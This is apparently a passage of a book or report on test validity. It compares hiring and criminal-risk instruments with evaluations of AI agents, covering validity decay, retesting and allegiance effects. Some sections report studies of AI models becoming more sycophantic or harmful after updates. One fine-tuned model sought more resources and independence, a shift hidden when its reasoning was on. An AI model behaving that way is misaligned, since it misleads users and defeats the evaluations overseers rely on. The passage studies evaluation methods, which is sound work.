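Good evidence from other settings can justify using a test, but the test's forecasts can still go out of date. An integrity test that predicts an employee's conduct in the first six months may do worse in the fifth year. An AI agent's test results may also become less predictive if a company gives the agent new tools a week after testing it.

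### Three reasons why validity falls

Validity can fall because the person, the job, or the measure of performance changes. A new salesperson may be shy with customers at first and get over it. The firm may promote them to a job that involves little selling. Or it may switch from managers' ratings to sales counts, which can lower the correlation even though nobody works differently.

The remedy for a decline in predictive accuracy depends on the cause. Retesting helps if the person has changed. If the job has changed, the firm may need a different test. If only the measure of job performance has changed, the forecast may still be sound.

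Psychologists call a criterion dynamic if people's ranks on it shift over time. If everyone improves by the same amount, ranks and validity stay the same. Some shifts in rank are due to chance, but Hofmann, Jacobs and Baratta's *Dynamic Criteria and the Measurement of Change* found systematic trends over time in the performance of individual insurance salespeople.

### How much validity declines

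*Adding a Dimension* (Hulin, Henry and Noon, 1990) covers 54 sequences in which researchers correlated a test with performance on at least three successive occasions. Validity fell in 44 of them, and the average change from the first occasion to the last was a drop of 0.15.

Gerald Barrett and colleagues argued in 1985 that such declines were statistical artefacts, caused by a narrower spread of performance or less reliable records in later periods. Hulin and colleagues corrected for both problems in the 14 sequences where they could, and the decline became steeper in 12 of them. The median corrected drop was 0.29, and the average without the two most extreme cases was 0.45.

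Those corrected figures are probably too high. Few studies reported reliability, so Hulin and colleagues usually substituted the correlation between neighbouring trials. Real changes in people's ranks lower that correlation too, so the correction treats some real change as noise. If ranks change fastest early in practice, this inflates the early validities most and exaggerates the fall in validity.

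Barrett, Alexander and Doverspike (1992), in *The Implications For Personnel-Selection Of Apparent Declines In Predictive Validities Over Time*, objected that few of the sequences came from field studies and that the inclusion rules left out a large body of relevant data. The first objection is serious because many of the sequences came from laboratory exercises such as tracking a moving target, and the shortest lasted eight minutes. They are good evidence that ranks change while people learn a skill, but weak evidence about how quickly an integrity test goes out of date.

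In one of those laboratory studies, Randall Dunham (1974) tried to separate changes in people from changes in the task by giving people ability tests before and after they practised a tracking task. If only their abilities had changed, the later tests should have correlated with final performance as strongly as the earlier tests did with initial performance. The later tests correlated with final performance more strongly than the earlier tests did, but they fell short of that level, so changing abilities explained only part of the decline.

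Some predictors stay accurate longer than others. At more than 20 law schools, admission test scores predicted law school grades less well in each successive year, but undergraduate grades predicted them about as well in the third year as in the first. Both predictors were compared with the same law school grades, so a change in how the schools graded can't be the whole explanation. Hulin and colleagues had no explanation for the difference.

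A test may still benefit an employer after its validity coefficient falls. People who see that they are behind their colleagues may try harder, while those ahead may relax. Differences among the staff then shrink, which lowers the coefficient, but the whole group may still perform better than the rejected applicants would have.

### The simplex pattern

When researchers correlate performance across many periods, neighbouring periods usually correlate most, and the correlation shrinks as the gap grows. Statisticians call this pattern a simplex. In the simplest version, each period correlates with the next at the same value, s, and the test is related to later performance only through performance in the first period. Then

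validity in period t = validity in period 1 × s^(t − 1)

With a validity of 0.40 in the first quarter of a year and a stability of 0.80 between quarters, the validities for the other three quarters are

0.40 × 0.80 = 0.32

0.40 × 0.80² = 0.26

0.40 × 0.80³ = 0.20

Random noise in the performance records would instead lower the correlation between every pair of quarters by the same amount, and the test would predict performance in the fourth quarter as accurately as in the first.

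An employer usually cares about performance over the whole year, and in this example the test correlates 0.34 with the average over the four quarters. A study of the first quarter alone would overstate the test's value somewhat, and a study of the fourth alone would understate it a lot. The decline will level off if the test measures something lasting as well as a person's starting level.

### Static and dynamic risk factors

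Criminologists sort predictors by whether they can change. A static risk factor is a fact about a person's history or background that treatment can't alter, such as age at first arrest. The number of earlier convictions is also static in this sense, although it can go up. Drug use, unemployment and hostility can change, so assessors often call them dynamic.

Douglas and Skeem (2005), in *Violence Risk Assessment*, adopt a stricter standard from Helena Kraemer and colleagues. To count as a "causal dynamic" risk factor for violence, a factor must meet three conditions:

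- It comes before violence and makes it more likely.
- It can change, either by itself or through treatment.
- When it changes, the likelihood of violence changes too.

Heavy drinking clearly meets the second condition and may meet the first, but it could still fail the third. If a man drinks with friends who start fights, and the friends are the real cause of his violence, he could stop drinking and be just as dangerous. The stricter standard is useful for deciding when to retest, because a change that doesn't affect the risk is no reason to repeat the assessment. From here on, "dynamic risk factor" has that stricter meaning.

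Douglas and Skeem also distinguish risk status, a person's risk compared with other people's, from risk state, the same person's risk at a given time. A parole officer can use static factors to decide which people to supervise most closely, but needs dynamic ones to notice that someone has become more dangerous since last month.

*Understanding dynamic risk factors for violence* notes that few studies have shown that changes in the commonly proposed factors reduce violent offending.

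### Whether the latest score beats the first

Repeated assessments can partly test whether changes in a person's score carry information about risk. If the changes do, the latest score should predict better than the first.

*Dynamic Risk Scales Decay Over Time*, by Lee, Babchishin and colleagues, made this comparison for Canadian men on probation or parole after sexual offences. The men's supervising officers assessed them with two instruments. The ACUTE-2007 has seven items that can change within days, such as access to victims, and adds five to ten minutes to a meeting. The STABLE-2007 has 13 items on slower-changing characteristics, such as impulsivity, and its interview usually takes at least an hour and a half.

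The table gives results for 4,221 men in British Columbia. The figures are similar to AUCs but also account for how soon each man reoffended.

| Instrument and outcome | First score | Latest score |
|---|---|---|
| ACUTE, sexual offence | 0.63 | 0.67 |
| ACUTE, violent offence | 0.63 | 0.67 |
| ACUTE, any offence or breach of conditions | 0.68 | 0.71 |
| STABLE, sexual offence | 0.69 | 0.70 |
| STABLE, violent offence | 0.65 | 0.66 |
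| STABLE, any offence or breach of conditions | 0.69 | 0.70 |

The latest score predicted better every time, but the gain was small for the ACUTE and tiny for the STABLE. In a smaller sample of 795 men, the latest ACUTE score was no better than the first at ranking men by risk of violent offences. Lee and colleagues also cite one earlier study of other instruments in which reassessment did not improve prediction.

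They report that scores predict best over the next 30 days and worse over longer periods. For sexual offences, the ACUTE's accuracy was 0.69 when they counted only offences within 30 days of an assessment and 0.65 when they counted those within 180 days. But the accuracy of the men's first scores fell similarly, from 0.67 to 0.63, even though most of those scores were old in both analyses, so much of the apparent decay may come from counting different offences.

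Lee and colleagues recommend repeating the ACUTE at every meeting, or at least every 30 days, and say their results favour repeating the STABLE every six months rather than every twelve. One of them, Karl Hanson, helped write both instruments. The advice on the ACUTE is still sensible because updating it takes little effort. For the STABLE, a gain of 0.01 may not justify another long interview.

### Years without an offence

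Risk can also fall while every static factor stays the same. In 2014 Hanson and other colleagues combined 21 samples totalling 7,740 men convicted of sexual offences. Of the men with high static scores, 22% committed a new sexual offence within five years of release. Of the men with equally high scores who had gone ten years without a new sexual offence, 4.2% committed one in the next five years.

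Some of the men probably changed as they got older. But a group's risk can fall even if nobody in it changes, because the most dangerous members reoffend early and drop out of the comparison. Suppose half the group always has a 40% chance of reoffending in any five years, and the other half always has a 4% chance. The group's average five-year risk is 22% at first. After ten years, 36% of the first half and 92% of the second half have not reoffended, and the average five-year risk among these people is 14%.

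The same reasoning applies to an AI agent that never changes. Six months without a broken agreement is evidence that the agent was reliable from the start, so the company should lower its estimate of the risk. If the company then replaces the agent's model, most of that evidence no longer applies.

### What changes in a deployed model

A model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, do not change on their own. If an agent keeps the same weights, instructions, tools and kind of work, a test from last year is as relevant as one from yesterday. Validity should therefore fall as changes accumulate rather than as time passes. If agents' ranks before and after each update correlated at 0.80, three updates would lower validity from 0.40 to about 0.20, whether they happened in a week or over two years.

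Companies often edit an agent's instructions and add tools, the agent may accumulate memories of past work, and its users change. The provider can also alter the software that runs the model. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) reports changes in a Claude model even though Anthropic says it never updates the weights or configuration behind an existing model name. The model began refusing two questions about veterinary matters. It reasoned before answering in 59% of runs in June and in every run of a later configuration. According to the paper, Anthropic can still change the systems that route requests and screen them for safety, and users can't select an earlier version of those systems.

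Some model names refer to whatever version the provider currently offers. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) compared its October tests of ChatGPT-5 with another team's mid-August tests under the same model name. In August, harmful behaviours such as sycophancy were about ten times as common as helpful ones such as pushing back, but in October the helpful behaviours were about ten times as common. A difference between the teams' methods could have contributed, but their results for GPT-4o were similar, so most of the change was probably in ChatGPT-5.

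Successor models can differ more, even in the same product line. *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (Ford, Van Doren and Dix, 2026) tested models from four families, and later their successors, on the same 726 prompts, all designed to provoke harmful replies. The newer GPT and Claude models gave harmful replies more often than their predecessors, and the newer Pixtral model gave them less often. But the families kept the same order, with Claude the safest and Pixtral the least safe. Four families is a small sample, but recidivism instruments showed a similar pattern when they were used in new countries, where the ranking held up better than the predicted rates. The result also helps explain why OpenAI's simulation had difficulty improving on forecasts that reused the previous release's rates.

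Some apparent changes in a model are only chance, because a model can write different code each time it gets the same request. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) describes a database function from Claude Sonnet 4 that passed every test one day and failed one the next, and suggests that the provider had changed something without announcing it. That is possible, but chance could also explain the difference.

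### Fine-tuning and the reasoning setting

In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) tested every model twice to measure chance variation. On questions about self-interest, two runs of an unchanged model typically differed by about 3 percentage points, so a difference of that size between two versions is weak evidence that the model changed.

Kaplan then changed two small open models by fine-tuning them, which means training a finished model further on a narrower set of examples. The examples were 6,000 medical questions with answers, and Kaplan varied the share of answers that were subtly harmful. The test, which was unrelated to medicine, used 30 questions with six wordings each to check whether the model would seek more resources, access or independence than its task required.

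The table shows the change, in percentage points, in how often each model declined, compared with the same model fine-tuned only on correct answers. Qwen can reason before it answers, and Kaplan tested it with this setting on and off. Llama has no such setting.

| Harmful share of training answers | Qwen, reasoning on | Qwen, reasoning off | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 | −4.7 | – |
| 50% | −0.9 | −15.0 | – |
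| 75% | −1.2 | −30.4 | −18.6 |
| 90% | −8.7 | −36.1 | −26.5 |
| 100% | −12.1 | −42.9 | −30.6 |

The Qwen model trained on 75% harmful answers seemed no different from the one trained on correct answers when reasoning was on, but the same weights declined 30 points less often when reasoning was off. A company that tested the model with reasoning on and later turned reasoning off to save money would have no warning of this difference.

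Both the training data and the reasoning setting meet Kraemer's third condition here, at least for answers to test questions. Kaplan could show this by changing one thing and holding the rest constant, whereas criminologists can't make a parolee lose his job to see whether he becomes violent. But the study covers only two small models and deliberately harmful training, so it doesn't show how much an ordinary update changes a large commercial model.

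A single overall score is a poor way to detect change. In a preliminary run covering seven dispositions, the average did not change even though self-interest clearly did. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* similarly found that one component of the bias halved while a related one stayed exactly the same.

### When to retest

*RADE* (2026), a framework for running language models safely, recommends testing every update on a fixed set of requests and on a fresh set. The fixed set makes versions comparable, and the fresh set shows whether the results hold for new kinds of requests. *RADE* measures drift as the share of requests on which the old and new versions differ in the type of outcome, such as answering or refusing.

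The share of games in which the old and new versions behave differently needs a baseline like Kaplan's. Suppose a bargaining agent has a 90% chance of keeping its agreement in each game. Two runs of the same unchanged agent will differ in 2 × 0.90 × 0.10 = 18% of games. If an update lowers the chance to 80%, the old and new versions will differ in 26% of games, which is not much more.

Comparing the percentages of agreements kept is simpler, but 100 games per version are too few to detect small changes reliably. The standard error of the difference is about 4 percentage points, so the change would have to be about 12 points for the tester to have an 80% chance of detecting it. The same chance of detecting a 3-point change would require about 1,600 games per version.

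Parole officers reassess people on a schedule because they get no notice when a person's impulse control gets worse. A company knows when it edits an agent's instructions, so it can retest the agent after most changes. It needs scheduled retests only for changes that are gradual or that the model provider doesn't announce.

| Event | What has changed | Response |
|---|---|---|
| New model version or fine-tuning | The agent | Repeat the full test |
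| New instructions, tools or reasoning setting | The agent | Repeat the full test with the new settings |
| Growing memory | The agent, gradually | Test a copy of the agent, with its memory, at intervals |
| Unannounced change by the provider | The agent | Repeat a small fixed set of games on a schedule |
| New kinds of supplier or contract | The job | Add games that resemble the new work |
| New grader for the logs | The measure | Regrade a sample of old logs |

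After the model or its job changes, the company has to compare scores with new logs as well as repeat the test. Repeating the test gives it a new score but doesn't show whether scores still predict broken agreements.

An AI agent's closest equivalents of static factors are its developer, how the developer trained the model, and the breaches already in the agent's logs. The stable order of the four model families suggests that these facts may help a company rank agents before it has any test results. But the company can't use them to tell whether instructions added last week made an agent less reliable.

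The company should average an agent's old and new game scores if nothing has changed, but rely mainly on the latest score after a major change.

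## Tests built from data and tests built from theory

Before anyone can retest an agent, someone has to choose the test's questions and decide how to score them. Test authors can keep the questions that are found to predict the criterion, or they can write questions to fit a theory of the attribute.

### Empirical keying

Empirical keying means choosing and weighting test items by how well they predicted the criterion in a sample. The best-known example is the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory (MMPI), a questionnaire from 1943 that psychiatrists and psychologists use in diagnosis. In outline, the method has five steps:

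1. Collect a large pool of statements about feelings, habits and beliefs.
2. Ask patients with a diagnosis, such as depression, and people without it whether each statement is true of them.
3. Keep the statements that the two groups answer differently, whatever the subject.
4. Give a point for each answer that is more common among the patients.
5. Check the total score on new patients and new comparison subjects.

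One statement on the depression scale is "I sometimes tease animals", and the answer "false" earns a point. Paul Meehl defended such items in 1945, ten years before his paper with Cronbach. *A Great Pioneer of Clinical Science Remembered* (Lilienfeld and Waller, 2005) recounts his argument that psychologists knew too little to predict what different kinds of people would say about themselves. In his words, an unexplained link between an answer and a disorder "puzzles us but does not disconcert us". On this view, the item is useful if depressed people deny teasing animals more often than other people do, whether or not they actually tease them less.

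Employers apply the same method to biographical questionnaires, which ask about matters such as past jobs, schooling and hobbies. A firm collects answers, waits for performance ratings, and gives the most weight to the answers that best separated good performers from poor ones. Any faults in the ratings carry over into the scoring key. If managers overrate talkative staff, applicants will score higher for giving answers that talkative people tend to give.

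### Construct-based development

In construct-based development, the test developer defines an attribute, writes items to cover the definition, and checks whether the scores relate to other measures as the theory predicts. Cronbach and Meehl argue that the extra work has a practical use, because counsellors often have to predict behaviour in situations for which nobody has calculated the test's validity, and they can do so only with some general idea of what the test measures.

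Loevinger (1957) compared criterion-based testing to boiling an egg. Someone who only wants to know how long an egg takes can boil one or two, but a cook who wants to do new things needs some chemistry. Loevinger thought that psychologists face few decisions as simple as boiling an egg. Revelle, in *The seductive beauty of latent variable models*, replies that boiling an egg is sometimes more useful than years of chemistry. Both arguments are reasonable, and the choice depends on the user. A company whose agents do the same job every month can use a criterion-based test, but one that keeps giving them new work needs a test built from theory.

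Meehl later moved toward Loevinger's position. By 1972, a critique by Douglas Jackson and evidence that theory-led questionnaires could be valid had persuaded him that the 1945 view was only "half-right". He still thought data should decide whether an item stays, but the item should also make sense to someone who knows the theory. The theory-led approach has its own weakness in practice. Schimmack complains in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology* that few researchers carry out the checks Cronbach and Meehl recommended, so the construct validity of many popular measures is unknown.

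The two methods also favour different items. If a test adds up k items, the validity of the total is

validity = k × v / √(k + k × (k − 1) × c)

where v is the average correlation of an item with the criterion and c is the average correlation between items. Take 20 items with a v of 0.15. If c is 0.30, the items form a consistent scale with a reliability of about 0.90, but its validity is only 0.26. If c is 0.05, the reliability falls to 0.51 and the validity rises to 0.48, because each item adds information that the others lack.

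Revelle shows the same effect with survey questions about household tasks. Four questions about tasks such as ironing correlated 0.58 with the respondent's gender, and four about tasks such as changing fuses correlated 0.54. A combination of two questions from each set correlated 0.71 with gender, although it measures no single attribute.

### Comparing the two kinds of biographical questionnaire

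The average validity of 0.38 for biographical questionnaires in the revised estimates from Sackett and colleagues applies only to empirically keyed ones. Rationally keyed questionnaires, whose developers decided in advance which answers should count, average 0.22. The lower end of the 80% credibility interval is 0.26 for empirical keys and 0.14 for rational keys, so even in a fairly unfavourable setting an empirical key predicts better than the average rational one.

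This comparison is not a controlled experiment, because the questionnaires differed in content as well as scoring, and researchers used them in different jobs and firms. Using overall performance as the criterion also favours the empirical keys, which are often fitted to it, whereas a rational scale may target something narrower, such as leadership. The figures come from *Meta-Analysis of Biodata in Employment Settings* (Speer, Tenbrink and colleagues, 2022), which covered 180 samples. It found similar validity for the two scoring methods when the ratings matched what the questionnaire was meant to measure.

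Hough and Oswald conclude in *Revisiting predictor–criterion construct congruence* that this match matters more than the scoring method. They cite an earlier review, co-written by Hough, that compared both methods against the same criteria and reached a similar result. A proper experiment would take applicants whose answers were not used to build the key, score their answers both ways, and compare both scores with the same later ratings.

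Empirical keys may also work less well outside the organisation where they were developed. Rothstein et al. (1990) note that developers usually build a key in one organisation, so they can't detect items that work only there. Rothstein and colleagues kept only items that performed adequately in several organisations, then tested the final key on about 11,000 supervisors in 79 organisations. In *Applying theory to the black box*, Siver and Christiansen found in two field studies that what a key measured changed with the criterion and with how closely the new setting resembled the original one.

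### Chance correlations, shrinkage and cross-validation

Empirical keying is risky with small samples because some useless items will correlate with the criterion by chance. Suppose a tester gives 20 AI models 100 questions that have nothing to do with how often they break agreements. With 20 cases, chance produces a correlation beyond 0.44 in either direction about 5% of the time, so about five of the 100 questions will seem to predict broken agreements. If the tester scores each of those five in the direction of its correlation and adds them up, the total will correlate at about 0.80 with broken agreements in these 20 models, even though its true validity is zero.

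This is overfitting, and the fall in accuracy when the tester applies the key to new cases is called shrinkage. A standard formula estimates it for k items weighted to fit n cases, where R is the correlation between predicted and actual outcomes:

adjusted R² = 1 − (1 − R²) × (n − 1) / (n − k − 1)

For a five-item test, an R of 0.60 shrinks to 0.36 with 20 cases but only to 0.59 with 200. The formula assumes that the tester chose the five items beforehand. It lowers the 0.80 above only to 0.71, because k doesn't include the 95 questions that the tester tried and dropped.

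Cross-validation is a safer check. The tester divides the 20 models into five groups of four, builds the key on 16 models, predicts the other four, and repeats this until each model has been predicted once. In each round, the tester has to choose the questions again using only those 16 models. If the tester first picks the best five questions using all 20 models, the held-out models have already influenced the key, and even random questions will seem to predict well.

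For AI, the empirical approach would be to fit a classifier to deployment outcomes. In the hypothetical bargaining study, the tester could record hundreds of features of each game, such as the length of replies and the number of counteroffers, and train a classifier to predict which deployments break the most agreements. The 200 deployments involve only ten model versions, so the classifier could learn to recognise a version by its writing style and predict that version's usual rate of broken agreements. If the tester splits the deployments at random, the same versions will appear in both halves and the classifier will seem accurate. Holding out whole versions would expose the problem, but ten versions are too few to build a scoring key.

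### A theory-led model of AI dispositions

Romero-Alvarado and colleagues start instead from a theory of how a disposition affects success, the hill-shaped curve described earlier. If a question's ideal band runs from l to u, a model with disposition θ succeeds with probability

P = σ(a(θ − l)) × σ(a(u − θ)) / σ(ar)²

Here σ(x) is 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), r is half the width of the band, and a sets how steep the sides are. The division makes the probability of success 1 at the middle of the band. The researchers increase a for narrow bands, which keeps the probability near one half at each limit.

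They put the band for risk aversion at −3 to 1 for the choice between $10, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. With their adjustment and a starting slope of 1, a model at −1 always chooses correctly, and the probability of a correct choice is about 90% for a model at 0, 54% at 1 and 17% at 2.

The limits come from GPT-4.1's judgment, not from data on how models answer. The researchers wrote a rubric that describes seven levels of each disposition, from −3 to +3, with examples. GPT-4.1 used it to judge the range of levels at which a model would still answer each question correctly. Suppose a model has to choose the pot with more money and has a bias toward red. Even a slight bias leads to the wrong choice if the red pot holds $100 and the blue one $101, but only a strong bias does if the blue pot holds $200.

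The first study covered colour preference, risk aversion, introversion and ultracrepidarianism, the tendency to give opinions on things one knows too little about. To see whether the estimates responded to a known change, the researchers used system prompts to instruct 12 models to show each disposition at each of the seven levels. The requested and estimated levels correlated at 0.90 or more in 37 of the 48 combinations of model and disposition. Introversion was the main exception, with a correlation of only 0.12 for one model. The test can therefore detect an instructed change, but the prompts named the same tendency that the questions measured, and uninstructed differences are harder to detect.

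### What the held-out predictions show

The researchers next tried to predict which of 360 questions a model would answer correctly. Each question came with a passage. Half the passages did not contain the answer, and for those the correct response was to say so. For each model, the researchers trained a random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees, on ratings of what each question demanded, then tested it on questions left out of training. The table shows average AUCs for nine models, which the researchers had prompted to be too reserved (−2), neutral (0) or too ready to answer (+2).

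| Prompted level | 18 capability ratings | Plus ultracrepidarianism | Plus all four dispositions |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.686 | 0.703 | 0.689 |
| 0 | 0.673 | 0.689 | 0.693 |
| +2 | 0.670 | 0.689 | 0.689 |

Adding the one relevant disposition raised the average AUC by less than 0.02, and it helped in 18 of the 27 combinations of model and prompt. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues then used six existing benchmarks, including law school and civil service exams, none designed around a disposition. When the forest was trained on other questions from the same benchmarks, adding disposition ratings raised the AUC by only 0.0015 (p = 0.38). When it was tested on a benchmark left out of its training, the gain was 0.019 (p = 0.007), and predictions improved for ten of 12 models.

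That pattern fits Cronbach and Meehl's argument that constructs are most useful in new situations, although the gain is small and related models are not independent cases. The abstract presents the research as evidence that dispositions estimated on one benchmark predict behaviour on others. These comparisons support the narrower claim that ratings of the questions help predict which questions a model will get right. The forests did not use the models' estimated dispositions or predict which model would behave worse, so the comparisons are evidence for the rubrics more than for the response curve.

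### The battery of 28 dispositions

The October 2026 battery from Romero and colleagues covers 28 dispositions in five groups: survival, needs, personality, influence and values. Each disposition has its own rubric. Specialists in AI, psychology and behavioural science took the definitions from research on people and machines. Cooperativeness, in the influence group, is separate from competitiveness because an agent can be high on both, as in a team sport.

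Each item was written to fall in a particular band, and a second model then judged which band it fell in. Agreement between the two varied widely by disposition. Among the dispositions with 420 items, agreement was highest for cooperativeness, where the bands matched exactly for 62% of items and were within one level of each other for 97%. For psychopathy, they matched exactly for only 6% of items, and for benevolence and universalism they were on average more than one level apart.

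Romero and colleagues haven't yet used the battery to estimate any AI system's disposition. They applied each rubric only to its own items, so nobody knows whether the cooperativeness items partly measure agreeableness or altruism, which have their own scales. They acknowledge that some distinctions from human psychology, such as the one between valuing power and needing it, may not hold for artificial agents.

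Each item in the battery tests only for too much cooperation or only for too little. A tester has to combine both kinds to find out whether an agent cooperates enough but not too much.

### Choosing an approach for AI tests

The theory-led approach works better when there are few models. The rubric fixes the scoring before any model takes the test, so even ten model versions can provide a fair, if imprecise, check of one score, though they are too few for choosing among hundreds of features. Empirical keying becomes practical with many cases and a narrower forecast. A company with a million logged conversations could fit a classifier to predict which conversations with its current agent will go wrong, but it would have to check the classifier again after changing the model.

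Theory also helps when the criterion changes. If a company stops counting broken agreements and starts counting misleading statements, testers need new outcome data to refit an empirical key. Testers with a rubric for honesty can write suitable items immediately, though they still need to check the items' validity for the new criterion.

Leaks into training data are a problem for both approaches. An empirical key can be hard to game while it stays secret, because the scored answers may have no obvious meaning. Once it leaks, testers need new outcome data to replace the items. A tester with a rubric can easily generate new items, so a model can't score well by memorising old ones. But the desirable answer is usually obvious, and rewording the items doesn't fix that.

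For the bargaining test, a sensible compromise is close to Meehl's later view. The tester would define keeping agreements in advance, write games to cover the definition, and fix one main score before looking at any logs. The tester would then use the logs to check whether that score predicts broken agreements. The tester would wait for many more model versions before using their data to reweight the games, and the new weights would have to predict how versions left out of the fitting behave.

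## Who conducts the validation study

The people who build a test often also run its validation study. Studies by people with a stake in a test tend to report higher accuracy than studies by others. Psychologists call this an allegiance effect, although the gap alone does not prove that anyone was biased.

A publisher that sells an integrity test has a financial stake, because it earns more if the test looks valid. A test's designer may want it to succeed for the sake of reputation and future grants, even if they earn nothing from sales. An expert witness may care little about the test but want to please the side paying for the assessment. These interests often overlap, since the designers of risk instruments can also sell manuals, run training courses and testify in court.

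### Studies by the designers of risk instruments

In 2013 three of the researchers behind the 2012 meta-analysis of risk instruments compared designers' studies of nine instruments with everyone else's. They had 83 studies, covering 104 samples and 30,165 people. They treated a rating of moderate or high risk as a prediction of offending and measured accuracy with the diagnostic odds ratio:

odds ratio = (flagged reoffenders / unflagged reoffenders) ÷ (flagged non-reoffenders / unflagged non-reoffenders)

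The ratio was 6.22 in the designers' studies (95% confidence interval 4.68 to 8.26) and 3.08 in the independent studies (2.45 to 3.88). A ratio of 1 is no better than chance.

Suppose an instrument flags 70 of every 100 people who reoffend. With an odds ratio of 3.08, it also flags about 43 of every 100 who don't. With an odds ratio of 6.22, it flags only about 27. If scores follow bell curves, these odds ratios correspond to AUCs of 0.69 and 0.79. The designers' instruments therefore looked more accurate by a margin that is large for this field, though not twice as accurate.

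The evidence for it is thin. Only 12 of the 104 samples came from designers, and no instrument had more than three of these. The comparison also mixes instruments, since 37 of the 92 independent samples used one of three instruments that had no designers' samples. More than half of those used the Psychopathy Checklist-Revised (PCL-R), which was designed to measure personality, not to predict crime. When the researchers counted moderate ratings as low risk, they found no clear gap (p = 0.31). When they counted an instrument's translators as designers, the odds ratios were 4.45 and 3.04, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.13).

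The finding on disclosure is firmer. Twenty-five of the studies had a designer or translator as an author, and none of the 25 included a conflict of interest statement disclosing this. Six of the 16 journals involved asked for such statements in their instructions to authors. Some authors may have made disclosures that the journals left out.

Earlier reviews had disagreed about whether the effect exists. Blair, Marcus and Boccaccini (2008), in *Is There an Allegiance Effect for Assessment Instruments?*, examined the VRAG, the Static-99 and a version of the VRAG for sexual offenders. Scores correlated 0.37 with reoffending in studies by the instruments' authors and 0.28 in independent studies. The gap remained when they left out the studies that introduced each instrument. Grant Harris, Marnie Rice and Vernon Quinsey, who helped write two of the three instruments, replied in 2010. They added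 unpublished studies, removed overlapping samples and found similar AUCs in both groups of studies, but reported no statistical test of the difference. A 2008 master's thesis supervised by designers of other risk instruments also found no gap.

The two reviews by people with ties to the instruments found no authorship effect, while the two by other researchers found one. Four reviews are too few to support a firm conclusion, but the pattern is a reason to include both kinds of researchers in the next review team.

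### Publishers of integrity tests

The gap is proportionally larger for integrity tests. Van Iddekinge and colleagues found a corrected validity for job performance of 0.27 in studies by test publishers and 0.12 in studies by others.

Harris and colleagues, replying for the publishers, objected to the implication that publishers produce biased research. Ones and colleagues argued that other explanations are likely. They also criticised the 2012 analysis for not examining its moderators in combination, for example by comparing publishers with others within the same type of study. The non-publishers' average would be lower for a reason unrelated to bias if they more often used the scales that Ones and colleagues don't accept as integrity tests.

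This is a fair objection to inferring bias from the gap, but it doesn't show that 0.27 is the better estimate. Ones and colleagues also had their own higher estimate from 1993 to defend.

### Explanations other than bias

Lilienfeld and Jones (2008), in *Allegiance Effects in Assessment*, suggest that "investigator effect" might be a better name, because nobody knows what causes the gap. Designers may simply use their instruments better, because they know the scoring rules thoroughly and may take more care to keep assessors consistent over a long study.

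Andrews, Bonta and colleagues (2011) suggest that the allegiance effect for the Level of Service instruments, which Andrews and Bonta helped to create, reflects how faithfully agencies implement them. Average validity rose from the 0.20s to the 0.40s as follow-up lengthened and the investigators' allegiance increased, so allegiance accounts for only part of the rise. In the 2013 meta-analysis, neither the assessors' training nor the agreement between them explained the gap. But training was reported for only 36% of the samples, so this was a weak check.

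Even if the whole gap between designers' results and independent results comes from designers using the tool better, most buyers should plan on the independent figure. A prison service whose staff get a short course can't expect the accuracy that designers achieve with assessors they trained themselves.

Designers may also choose people who suit the instrument. In the 2013 meta-analysis, nine of the designers' 12 samples used violence alone as the outcome, compared with 39 of the 92 independent samples. Adjusting for type of offence, ethnicity and age did not shrink the estimated gap between designers' and independent studies, though it made the estimate less certain (p = 0.08). When samples differ, the study whose population most resembles the user's own is the best guide, whoever conducted it.

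Selective publication is a form of bias that can inflate the average even when every study is sound. In the earlier example, 100 identical firms each test 68 people, and the true validity is 0.20. About 37 of the firms find a statistically significant correlation, and those correlations average about 0.32. A publisher who released only those 37 studies would create a gap larger than the one Blair and colleagues found.

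Journals may also reject weak results, but that would affect designers and outsiders alike. Selective publication explains the gap only if designers are less willing than outsiders to submit weak results. The 2013 meta-analysis couldn't test this because only two of the designers' samples were unpublished.

Dalton, Aguinis and colleagues (2012), in *Revisiting the file drawer problem in meta-analysis*, also found average correlations of 0.227 in published articles and 0.228 in doctoral dissertations, which suggests that unpublished results are not generally weaker. This is less reassuring for commercial tests than for research in general, because a test's validity is the result its publisher most wants to be high, whereas these averages come from whole tables of correlations, many of which were probably incidental to the study's main question.

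Researchers can also leave out some of a study's results. Lilienfeld and Jones cite a survey of medical trials in which about 20% of outcomes went unreported. The unreported outcomes were about twice as likely to be non-significant as significant. Among researchers who insisted that they had reported everything, 32% had described at least one outcome in their methods that did not appear in their results.

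### Experts hired by one side

An experiment can rule out most of these alternatives. Daniel Murrie, Marcus Boccaccini and colleagues reported one in *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?* (2013). Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court* describes the method. The researchers offered forensic psychologists and psychiatrists free training in the PCL-R and the Static-99 if they would return to score case files for $100 each. Three weeks later, 108 came back. A retired lawyer spent 15 minutes with each, posing as a prosecutor to half and as a defence lawyer to the rest. They all then scored the same offenders from the same files, and only four guessed that the case was invented.

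Experts who thought they were working for the prosecution gave higher risk scores than those who thought they were working for the defence. On the PCL-R, where 30 is the usual cut-off for psychopathy, the average difference was about three points. When the researchers paired every prosecution expert with every defence expert, the prosecution expert's score was more than six points higher in 29% of pairs. Ordinary scoring error should produce a gap that large in fewer than 3% of pairs. The largest effect was 0.85 standard deviations, which would put the average prosecution expert above about 80% of the defence experts.

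In real cases, lawyers can choose experts who already lean their way. *When experts disagreed, who was correct?* (Rufino, Boccaccini and colleagues, 2012) cites research on proceedings to detain sexual offenders in which the state's experts reported much higher PCL-R scores than the defence's. Selection can't be the whole explanation, because the researchers in the experiment assigned experts to sides at random.

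The effect was smaller on the Static-99, which leaves less to the assessor's judgment than the PCL-R does. Fixed scoring rules therefore seem to help, but they don't govern how an expert presents the score. Chevalier, Boccaccini and colleagues surveyed 109 evaluators for *Static-99R Reporting Practices in Sexually Violent Predator Cases* and found that those who usually worked for the defence were more likely to favour ways of reporting that convey the lowest possible risk.

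The experiment shows that professionals can shift their scores without realising it after only a short talk with a lawyer. An instrument may therefore be less accurate in court than in a validation study, where assessors usually aren't working for either side. But the experiment tested hired experts, not instrument designers, so it doesn't prove that bias causes the authorship effect.

### Who has the data on AI models

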